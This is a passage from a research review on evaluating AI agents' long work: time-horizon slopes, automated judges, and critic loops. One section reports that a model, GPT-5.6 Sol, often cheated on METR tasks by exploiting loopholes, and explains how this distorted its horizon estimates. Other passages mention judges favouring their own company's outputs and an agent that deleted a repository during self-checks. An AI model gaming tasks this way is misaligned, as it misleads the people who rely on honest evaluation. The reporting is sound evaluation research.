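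METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, so the rankings can differ a little. But in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the alternatives, including separate slopes. The measured differences between models' slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise. Converting scores into hours still helps show how large an improvement is, but a longer horizon mainly means that a model did better on METR's software tasks overall. It isn't separate evidence of a special ability to sustain long work, so there is little reason to expect it to predict expert ratings much better than other good tests of agents do.

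No published study appears to have compared horizons with expert ratings while holding general capability fixed. A study could do this by varying how much a single model reasons and measuring both. Half of the data already exists, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning raised GDPval scores by up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3. If METR measured horizons at the same settings, the results could show whether the extra reasoning that lengthens a model's horizon also raises experts' ratings of its work, without differences in age, company or training affecting the comparison.

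## Why success falls with task length in some studies and not in others

On METR's software tasks, a given agent is clearly more likely to fail at long tasks than at short ones. It is only slightly more likely to in the MIT survey of workplace writing, and doesn't seem to be any more likely to on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These studies measured how success changes with task length in different units, so the results must be converted before they can be compared.

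### Slopes in one unit

The effect of task length can be measured as the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average drop at roughly 0.6 on METR's software tasks. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks.

The MIT slope of 0.27 is for a tenfold increase in task length. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the MIT slope per doubling is 0.27 × 0.301, or about 0.08. The β of 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a formula with natural logarithms, so multiplying it by 0.693 gives the slope per doubling, 0.42. Opus 4.6 therefore has a flatter curve than METR's average model, whose slope is 0.6 per doubling.

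Two details confirm that METR's average slope of 0.6 is per doubling of task length. METR equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds of success per doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28. A slope of 0.6 per doubling also makes the 50% horizon five times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long.

| Results | Slope per doubling | Success after one doubling, starting from 50% |
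|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average model | 0.60 | 35% |
| METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.42 | 40% |
| METR's cutoff for a useful horizon | 0.25 | 44% |
| Freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 | At most about 0.2 | 45% or more |
| MIT survey, steepest job family | 0.12 | 47% |
| MIT survey, all tasks | 0.08 | 48% |

The cutoff comes from METR's attempt to calculate horizons for nine existing benchmarks. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25, because human time predicted success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. The overall MIT slope is a third of this cutoff, and the slope for the steepest job family is only about half of it. The value of 0.25 is a convention, but the MIT slopes are low enough that they would also fall below a slightly different cutoff.

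GDPval isn't in the table because its published results don't include a slope.

### What a stricter standard does to a horizon

The slope also determines how much a time horizon shrinks when reviewers become stricter. Suppose a stricter standard lowers the log-odds of success by d at every task length, and the slope is b per doubling. Each halving of task length restores b, so it takes d/b halvings to get back to 50%. The horizon shrinks by a factor of

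2^(d/b)

If d is 1, a 50% chance of success on a task falls to 27%. At METR's average slope of 0.6, the horizon becomes about three times shorter, so a ten-hour horizon would fall to about three hours. At the MIT slope, it becomes about 5,000 times shorter, so the same horizon would fall to about seven seconds. The agent's success rate on any given task would fall by the same amount in both cases.

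The published MIT curves show this with real ratings. The curve for sufficient quality is 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t, with t in minutes. It reaches zero, and therefore 50% success, when log₁₀ t is 3.78, or about 6,000 minutes. The same calculation for the other two levels of quality gives:

| Quality | Average success | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60.0% | About 100 hours |
| Average | 49.7% | About 2.6 hours |
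| Superior | 27.0% | About 0.2 seconds |

Raising the required quality from sufficient to average lowers the models' success rate by about 10 percentage points but shortens the implied horizon by a factor of almost 40. If success fell with task length at METR's average slope, the same drop, about 0.4 in log-odds, would shorten the horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

These MIT horizons are useful only for showing how unreliable such estimates can be. Because of rounding in the published coefficients alone, the horizon for sufficient quality could be anywhere from 82 to 123 hours. Most tasks in the survey take between one and ten hours, so the 100-hour horizon relies on the few much longer tasks, and the 0.2-second horizon is far outside the data. The choice of analysis matters even more. If the slope were 0.17 per tenfold increase in task length, as Mertens and colleagues found within occupations,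 and the success rate on a typical task stayed the same, the horizon for sufficient quality would be over 800 hours.

The formula gives more reasonable results for software, where the slope is steeper. METR's maintainers accepted about 23% of the agents' patches, while 58% passed the tests, a difference of 1.5 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.6, this would shorten a horizon about sixfold, close to the reduction METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agreement is rough because METR measured its average slope on different tasks.

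#### Fast doublings and slow improvement

Progress expressed as a horizon also looks faster when the slope is flat. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than the roughly four-month doubling METR found on its software tasks from 2024. But the log-odds of success in the MIT survey rose by only 0.41 a year, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 60%. METR's three doublings a year, at a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, amount to a rise of 1.8, enough to raise it to 86%. METR's models therefore improved about four times as fast on tasks of a fixed length, even though their horizon took longer to double.

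Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a success rate can't go above 100%, but a horizon has no upper limit. The same trend can therefore make models seem to converge when measured by success rate and to move apart when measured by horizon. They argue that the right measure depends on what users value. An engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours benefits from a higher success rate on tasks of that length and may gain little from a longer horizon.

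### Noise can't explain most of the difference

Errors in the ratings and in the estimated task lengths both flatten the curve of success against length, so the MIT slope is probably too low. But errors in length alone seem unlikely to have reduced a true slope of 0.6 to 0.08. More than 85% of the variation in the raters' length estimates (on a logarithmic scale) would have to be error, which would make the estimates nearly worthless.

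If the raters estimated lengths about as accurately as METR does, the true slope would be about 0.15 per doubling. If, in addition, a third of the ratings were unrelated to the quality of the answers, the slope would be about 0.23. That is still less than 40% of METR's average slope, and correcting for the errors in METR's task lengths would raise its slope too.

The variety of occupations can't explain the flat MIT slope either, since the slope within occupations is even lower, at about 0.05 per doubling. Variety is still a plausible explanation for the Center for AI Safety's flat result on freelance projects.

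When success rates are very low, a decline can be hard to see in percentage points. If doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, a 50% success rate falls by 15 points but a 5% rate falls by only 2. Measuring the slope in log-odds removes this distortion, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few successes.

### Longer tasks don't always need more steps

Longer work is harder when it requires more steps that all have to succeed. In a simple model used by Fogelson and colleagues, a task has n independent steps and the agent fails each one with probability ε, so its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task with 69 steps and a 25% chance with 138 steps. METR's average slope is flatter, since doubling task length lowers success from 50% to 35%, but it is much closer to this model than the MIT slope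 is.

The model suggests that length matters so little in the MIT survey because the language models wrote one short text for every task. The time a human needs therefore grows much more than the number of steps the language models have to get right. Mertens and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, their slope reflects how many dependent steps a task requires, though their results don't depend on this interpretation.

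METR found something similar with questions about videos. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14 per doubling of length. METR suspects that a question about an hour-long video often involves only a few moments, so the number of steps hardly changes with video length. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would take to answer, since a person can skip through the video.

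To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

Success can also fall steeply with task length because the longer tasks are harder in other ways. METR suspects this is true of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems on which it found a strong relationship between length and success. Making an easy problem longer without making it harder might therefore reduce success much less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed appeared to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small, but the result suggests that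 a relationship measured on one model may not hold for a better one.

These results also cast doubt on some published horizons. When a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 to calculate the horizon. The actual slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper, so this assumption turned o4-mini's high score into a far longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

#### Computer work in OSWorld 2.0

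Tasks in the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 involve much longer chains of steps than those in the MIT survey. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a typical task in which an agent has to file an expense claim. The agent reads the reimbursement rules, finds receipts in an email account, checks them against bank records and fills in an old web form. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what it should submit. Trained annotators timed the tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

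GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model tested completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, or any task longer than that. If the short tasks typically take half an hour, the fall from about 22% to at most 10% implies a slope of at least 0.4 per doubling of task length. This estimate is rough because the groups of tasks are small, but it is several times the MIT slope.

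The scoring probably contributes to the decline. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent has to pass all of them to complete a task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints but only 6% of tasks with 54, even though its work was equally good on both. XLANG Lab reports that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks while completion fell towards zero. A client who could use a nearly finished result might therefore see a smaller effect of length.

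The 500-step limit might also have hurt the agents on long tasks, especially Opus 4.7, which averaged 318 steps when it took one action at a time. The limit is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

Length still doesn't account for everything that makes these tasks hard. XLANG Lab classified a task as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if their average partial score was above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer "only partially" to general computer use.

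However, the 11.1% figure is weak evidence for this because it represents a single task. The published percentages fit only one division of the 108 tasks, in which nine are easy. There is more data on tasks that take humans over two hours, and human time is a better guide to difficulty for agents there, since 76.3% of those tasks were also hard for agents.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Some tasks are so well suited to an agent that it can do long ones reliably, while others defeat it within an hour. Averaging the two can produce a flat curve. Suppose half of all tasks are of a hard kind, on which the agent has a 50% chance of success at 30 minutes. The other half are of an easy kind, on which its chance is still 50% at 30 hours. Within each kind, every additional minute carries the same risk of failure:

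| Task length | Hard kind | Easy kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 98% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 95% | 51% |
| 4 hours | Under 1% | 91% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 83% | 42% |

Between two and eight hours, average success falls by only 9 points, a slope of about 0.19 per doubling, because the agent already fails nearly all of the hard tasks at two hours and can still do the easy ones well beyond that. Somebody who looked only at the average might conclude that length hardly matters and give the agent a hard two-hour task, which it would probably fail.

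*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A task's hazard is the risk that an agent fails at a given moment, if it has succeeded up to then. The philosopher Toby Ord and others had inferred from METR's curves that this risk declines as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao shows that any curve of METR's form with a slope up to 0.69 per doubling could come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk. METR's average slope of 0.6 is below this limit. Rising risks can produce the same curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell how risk changes within a task.

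Repeated attempts at the same task also help test whether the risk of failure is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of exposure to the same risk. Using METR's data, Zhao estimates that leading models were about as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as once at tasks of roughly 80 to 86 minutes. Doubling a task's length therefore seems to lower the chance of success more than having to do the task twice.

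One explanation is that mistakes accumulate, making the later parts of a task riskier. Another is that a two-hour task is often more than twice as difficult as a one-hour task. Zhao's analysis can't separate these explanations, and it assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones. In METR's newer task collection, the evidence for a rising risk disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. Zhao finds no clear evidence that the risk declines, but this doesn't rule out a decline. A proper test would give agents the same task at several lengths and repeat each version, which METR's tasks don't allow.

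*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks of the same kind, using 120 tasks in a simulated environment, with 20 in each of six categories. An AI assistant sees what a simulated person sees and tells them what to do. In one task, the assistant guides a new laboratory worker through putting away 14 bottles of chemicals and clearing up broken glass. The program checks the final position and state of the objects. The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

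Success dropped quickly as tasks got longer, especially in step-by-step guidance and planning. Success also varied by category. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, succeeded on 85% of tasks that called for a decision, often based on a single scene, but on 20% of guidance tasks and 25% of planning tasks.

The study supports the idea that mixing can hide an effect of length, but its slope can't be added to the comparison. Wang and colleagues measured length by the number of actions the person needs with a perfect assistant, rather than by the time a human takes. With 20 tasks per category, a 20% success rate is only four successes, so the curves for individual models are noisy. Another AI model played the person, and real people might recover from bad instructions more often.

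The nature of the work seems to matter more than who grades it. The two flattest results, from MIT and the Remote Labor Index, come from human judgments, while METR's steep slope comes from automated grading, and neither InteractiveWorld nor OSWorld 2.0 used expert ratings. But GDPval's experts also preferred AI work less often on longer tasks, and automated grading produced flat results on the video questions. METR also found no significant relationship between a job's price and o1's success on the freelance coding benchmark SWE-Lancer, though price is only a rough measure of length.

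### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

Even with an automated grader, someone has to decide what counts as success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated by breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways, according to R&D World:

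| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a larger difference than METR found when it replaced automated grading with maintainers' decisions. At a slope of 0.6, a 24-fold increase would require the model's chance of success on an 11.3-hour task to rise from 50% to about 94%. The actual rise may have been smaller, because the cheating affected several long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would probably flatten the curve as well as raise it, and a flatter curve can put the 50% point far beyond the longest tasks.

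There is also very little data on such long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed some of the most informative results. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

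Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who needs the work done as requested. But an agent that exploits a loophole might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting cheating as success may overstate it, because the model gets credit for work it may never have done.

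## Automated judges in place of experts

Expert ratings of long work are scarce mainly because they are expensive. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert's first review of a task cost $86 in median wages, and the average comparison took over an hour. Each model needed 1,980 comparisons. Even at an hour each, these would take nearly a year of full-time work and cost about $94,000 per model.

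Longer tasks probably take longer to review. A first review took 109 minutes for work that takes an expert 404 minutes, or 27% as long. At the same ratio, one review of a 40-hour project would take nearly 11 hours. Better work also takes longer to judge. Reviews on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in 2025 were quick because the flaws were obvious, and as agents produce fewer such flaws, evaluators have to look through more of each deliverable.

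An automated judge is an AI model that reviews agents' work in place of an expert. It receives the brief, one or more outputs and usually the reference files. It returns a preference between two outputs, a score for a single output, or a pass or fail on each item of a rubric (a list of requirements for the task).

In one GDPval task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, a sound technician has to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band. An automated judge could compare two plans and pick the better one, or it could use a rubric to check, for example, whether the drummer's monitor is at the ten o'clock position and whether the plan includes the bass player's accordion. Unlike a fixed test suite, the judge can also assess whether the plan is easy to read, but someone has to check how well its verdicts match those of experts.

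### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI calls its judge for GDPval an "automated grader", but it is an AI model based on GPT-5, trained to compare deliverables as the experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues measured its agreement with an expert on each output as

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

H is the expert's verdict and A is the automated judge's. Each is 1 if the verdict favors the AI's work, 0 if it favors the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on average, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

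It is hard to tell from a five-point gap whether the judge is nearly as good as an expert, because the professional's work usually won. A judge that ignored the files and always preferred the professional would agree with experts at least 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o, whose work won or tied only 12.5% of comparisons. Across the five launch models with published scores, it would average at least 67%, slightly more than OpenAI's judge, even though it would give every model a score of zero. OpenAI's average may weight the models differently, but 66% agreement isn't enough to show that a judge's scores are accurate.

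The judge agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Unlike random errors, which mostly cancel out over hundreds of verdicts, a consistent preference for one company's style would skew the overall result.

The judge also can't grade some tasks. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, including three that require running software in languages other than Python. The judge has no internet access and handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper and faster option but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

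### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same 220 tasks for a separate ranking called GDPval-AA. It runs every model in its own scaffold, Stirrup, and has AI judges compare the models' deliverables. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a second-hand account, the first version had one judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each comparison goes to one of them, which isn't told which models did the work and receives documents as extracted text and images. Comparisons with audio or video go to Gemini.

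The results become Elo ratings. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed results most likely, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so one rating has to be fixed, and the current version sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In the late-November ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, give or take 26 points. The rating formula gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 82% chance of beating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a task, but this isn't a win rate against professionals. The next two models are within ten points of the lead, too close to separate.

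For a while, the scale was anchored to professionals, whose performance Artificial Analysis (2026) set at 1000 in June. According to systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5.5 was then rated 1531. That rating implies it would beat a professional about 96% of the time, but in OpenAI's own GDPval results it won or tied only 84.9% of the time. The Elo figure should be the lower of the two, because it counts a tie as half a win.

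Different judges and scaffolds may explain some of this discrepancy, but the size of the lead also depends heavily on the formula. If model A beats model B in 75% of comparisons and B beats professionals in 75%, the formula predicts that A beats professionals in 90%, even if nobody has compared them directly. Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so the gap between a leading model and a professional is probably inferred through several such steps, and an error in any of them affects the result.

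The current version also corrects for unreliable judges, which makes the ratings harder to convert into win rates. In the standard form of the correction, a judge reports the true preference with probability q and the opposite one otherwise, so the same verdicts can produce quite different ratings depending on q. Suppose the judges prefer model A to model B in 75% of comparisons. With perfect judges, A leads by 191 points. If q is 0.9, the true preference for A is about 81%, and the lead is 255 points.

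A rating also doesn't show which aspect of the work the judges liked. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase, which uses tasks from simulated multi-week projects. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and Astra improved on analysis but got worse on presentation. Weaker presentation might have lowered its GDPval-AA rating too. Astra may also have put less work into each document, since it took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45.

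### The Remote Labor Index's judge

The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge work on RLI. It opens the professional's and the AI's deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the AI's work is acceptable.

The Center calibrated the judge on four older agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of their work, and the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then applied the judge to two newer models. The counts below follow from the published percentages, assuming the judge rated all 240 projects for each model.

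| Work judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Minimum wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, 960 deliverables | 32 (3.3%) | About 30 (~3%) | – |
| GPT-5.5, 240 deliverables | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 240 deliverables | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 25 |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Even if it accepted every deliverable that passed human review, more than half of the work it accepted from each model would have failed that review.

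The calibration couldn't have prevented this, because it matched only the total number of deliverables accepted. A judge that accepted 32 entirely different deliverables from the older agents would also have passed. The calibration also depends on bad work by newer models being as easy to recognise as bad work by older ones. The judge accepted at most about 3% of the older agents' unacceptable deliverables, but at least 11% of those from each newer model.

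The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's poor computer skills. A judge has to inspect the work in professional software, which today's agents operate badly. The Center's example is GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign, which included a picture made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model. A judge that never opened the 3D file would see only the convincing picture. The Center doesn't report how its judge rated this project, so the example shows only how the judge could be fooled.

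Another possible cause is the AI critic that helped the newer agents revise their work. If the critic and the judge miss the same faults, revision would fix the faults the judge can detect and leave the rest. If poor computer skills were the cause, wrong acceptances would be more common on 3D and design projects than on written or data work, but the Center hasn't published results by project type.

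The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, and it placed both newer models well above the rest. But this was a fairly easy test, since the newer models were far ahead. Release dates alone had a correlation of 0.79 with automation rates for the seven models compared earlier. The judge also accepted almost the same number of projects from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, 43 and 45, while people accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's.

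### Rubric grading of long professional work

Experts can do much of their work in advance by writing a rubric, which a judge can then apply to any number of models. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, the agent reads case documents and writes memos, disclosure schedules and similar files. Each of the 120 tasks has 44 to 90 criteria, and three AI judges mark each one pass or fail.

A document can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact, because nobody can list all possible mistakes in advance. In studies by Harvey, the legal AI company behind the test, invented facts often decided which of two otherwise thorough documents experts chose. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check, in which one judge lists statements that the case documents contradict or don't support, and another decides which of these objections are justified. A single justified objection, if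 serious, reduces the task's score to zero.

This check doesn't cover legal correctness or citations to case law, so a memo that relies on a nonexistent court decision could pass unless one of the criteria happens to catch it. Similarly, the rubric judge in AA-Briefcase is instructed to assess whether citations are present, specific and well formed, but it has no access to the sources, so a specific but false citation can meet that standard.

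Requiring a document to pass every criterion also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets. A perfect document judged on 55 criteria, the median in Harvey LAB-AA, would pass them all 0.99^55, or 58%, of the time. The benchmark also reports how many documents miss just one or two criteria, which helps separate near misses from poor work.

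Artificial Analysis appears to publish no figures on how often these rubric judges agree with experts. *Into the Unknown* has the most relevant figures for long work. In that paper, GPT-6 Astra agreed with all of the scientists' criticisms about unmet goals but only 69% of those about scientific quality. This suggests that judges are better at checking stated goals than at recognising good science. The real rate of missed problems could be higher, since these figures leave out faults the rubric didn't cover.

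### Where a judge is accurate enough

Automated judges seem accurate enough to rank models of clearly different quality. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. Long professional work usually has no known answers, so RLI's result is more relevant here, although it covers few models.

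A judge could also reduce the number of deliverables people review. For GPT-5.5 on RLI, evaluators could have reviewed only the 43 projects the judge accepted instead of all 240. This works only if the judge rarely rejects good work, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't report how often it rejects good work. Checking a small sample of the rejections wouldn't be enough to find out. If evaluators checked 50 of the 197 rejected projects and found none acceptable, the judge could still have wrongly rejected about 11, compared with the 15 projects that people accepted in total.

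An automated judge isn't accurate enough to establish what share of an agent's work clients would accept, or whether a particular document is safe to use without review. When RLI's judge accepted work from new models, it was usually wrong, and calibrating it on older models had not revealed this problem.

Automated judges could also misrepresent how quality changes with task length. Mistakes can be harder to find in long deliverables, so a judge may wrongly accept a larger share of them. Suppose experts would accept 30% of short projects and 10% of long ones. If the judge accepts all the good work, plus 5% of the bad short projects and 20% of the bad long ones, its acceptance rates will be about 34% and 28%, and the threefold drop in expert acceptance will look small. No one appears to have published agreement between judges and experts by task length, so steady scores from an automated judge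 are poor evidence that length doesn't affect quality.

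## Methods for raising the quality of long work

The agents with the best scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) had a second agent review each deliverable, then revised it before submitting it. Other methods change the agent's instructions, involve a human reviewer or train the model on expert-written standards. Few researchers have tested any of these methods by asking people to rate the finished work.

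### A separate critic

The Center for AI Safety added a worker–critic loop because agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely check it critically. The worker reads the brief and produces the files. The critic then opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker revises until the critic accepts the work or the project's budget runs out. A critic should easily catch many of the faults seen in 2025, such as missing files and truncated videos.

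The Center reports that the loop improves results, but it gives no figure for the loop's effect alone, and nobody else seems to have published one. To measure the effect, the Center could run one model with and without the critic and ask evaluators to compare the two versions of each project. The comparison would also show improvements in work that still isn't good enough to accept.

Repeated revision can be expensive. If Claude Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average price of $633 for the professionals' work. The real cost must be lower, since the Center chose budgets that most projects wouldn't exhaust. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable deliverables.

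The closest test with human ratings is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used seven coding models to compare 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. The agent checks its own work in 13 of these methods, and a separate critic checks it in the other four. The critic starts afresh and can run the work but not change it. In two of the four methods, it also receives a record of the agent's steps. The critic reports what it finds, and the agent makes the repairs.

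For the human ratings, agents attempted 18 visual tasks, such as making a playable game or a 3D product configurator. Raters compared versions made with and without each checking method, but didn't know which was which. The net preference is the percentage of comparisons the checked version won minus the percentage it lost. The other two columns show gains in completion, in percentage points, on about 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench is a collection of command-line tasks with automated graders.

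| Method | Net preference | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | −3.2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | −3.2 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check at the end | +2.7 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | +13.2 to +23.8 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

A net preference of 23.8 means the checked version won about 62% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Each design had at most 252 comparisons, so chance could move its result by around 12 points in either direction. The small negative values for self-checking may therefore be noise, and the results aren't precise enough to rank the four critic designs reliably.

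The average also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which gained between 71 and 92 points with a critic. Without it, the best design's average gain would fall from about 24 points to between 12 and 16, and the weakest design's average would fall to between 0 and 4. The raters worked for an internal company team and weren't clients. The result is still encouraging, because raters preferred the reviewed work for all seven models in the two designs where the critic saw only the task and the agent's changes.

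In one Terminal-Bench task, the critic found an error that the agent's own testing had missed. The agent had to write a search pattern for dates in a log file, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed. Self-checking can also do damage. On another task, an agent told to check its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, removed a necessary part of the setup and failed. The same model passed without the instructions.

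The critic was a fairly cheap model, and its reviews and the resulting revisions raised the average cost by only 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench. Further reviews helped less. In one design, the first review raised completion from 56.8% to 62.7%, and three more rounds raised it to 66.1%. The agent also needs time to act on the review. In one run, the critic confirmed a real fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

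### Looking at the finished file

For GPT-5's work on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt to catch formatting faults. It requires the agent to convert every page or slide to an image and look for text that is cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The agent then runs a program to detect blank pages and misplaced text, compares the deliverable with the instructions, and opens the final files to make sure they work. It fixes any formatting problem it finds and then repeats all the checks.

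Looking at an image of a file can reveal faults that don't show in its source. A PowerPoint file contains the text, font and position of each box, but the program that opens it works out where the lines break. Suppose a 50-character heading sits in a box 20 cm wide. In a font whose characters average 0.38 cm, the heading is 19 cm long and fits. If the client's computer lacks that font and substitutes one averaging 0.42 cm, the heading needs 21 cm. It then runs onto a second line and covers the chart below, even though the source hasn't changed.

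The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs probably had a similar cause. The prompt bans a special hyphen that is valid text but displays badly on some computers. The client may see a square where an agent reading the source sees an ordinary hyphen.

With the new prompt, the share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate among expert graders rose by 5 percentage points. But the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. Since GPT-5 inspected its deliverables in nearly every run, it must often have overlooked these errors or failed to fix them.

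Zhang and colleagues' starting instructions also asked agents to render visual work and try it out, but human raters saw no improvement. The GDPval prompt is much more detailed, which may explain the different results. The tasks and models also differed, and Zhang and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

A critic has to inspect both the rendered result and the source. GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign for RLI showed that an image alone isn't enough, and a spreadsheet can look perfect while one of its formulas leaves out a row.

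### More reasoning, more attempts and a fuller brief

More reasoning raised the GDPval scores of GPT-5 and o3 by a few points, perhaps because it gives a model a chance to find mistakes before delivering its work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also improved GPT-5's scaffold. They let the agent fetch web pages from inside its workspace and had it produce four versions of each deliverable. Another copy of GPT-5 then picked the best. Choosing among several attempts helps when an agent can do a task but not reliably. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of matching the professional's work, at least one of the four would do so 86% of the time (1 − 0.61⁴). The real benefit must be much smaller, because an agent that misunderstands a brief will probably do so in all four attempts, and the judge won't always choose the version an expert would.

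A fuller brief helps when the agent doesn't know what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the opposite change, and experts rated GPT-5's work lower when the requests were shortened. This test used an earlier set of tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with their main results. Writing a fuller brief also takes time, which their formula for time savings leaves out.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't break down the gains from any of these changes by task length, so a 5-point average gain might come mostly from tidier two-hour documents, with little improvement on work that takes a week.

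### Revision after human feedback

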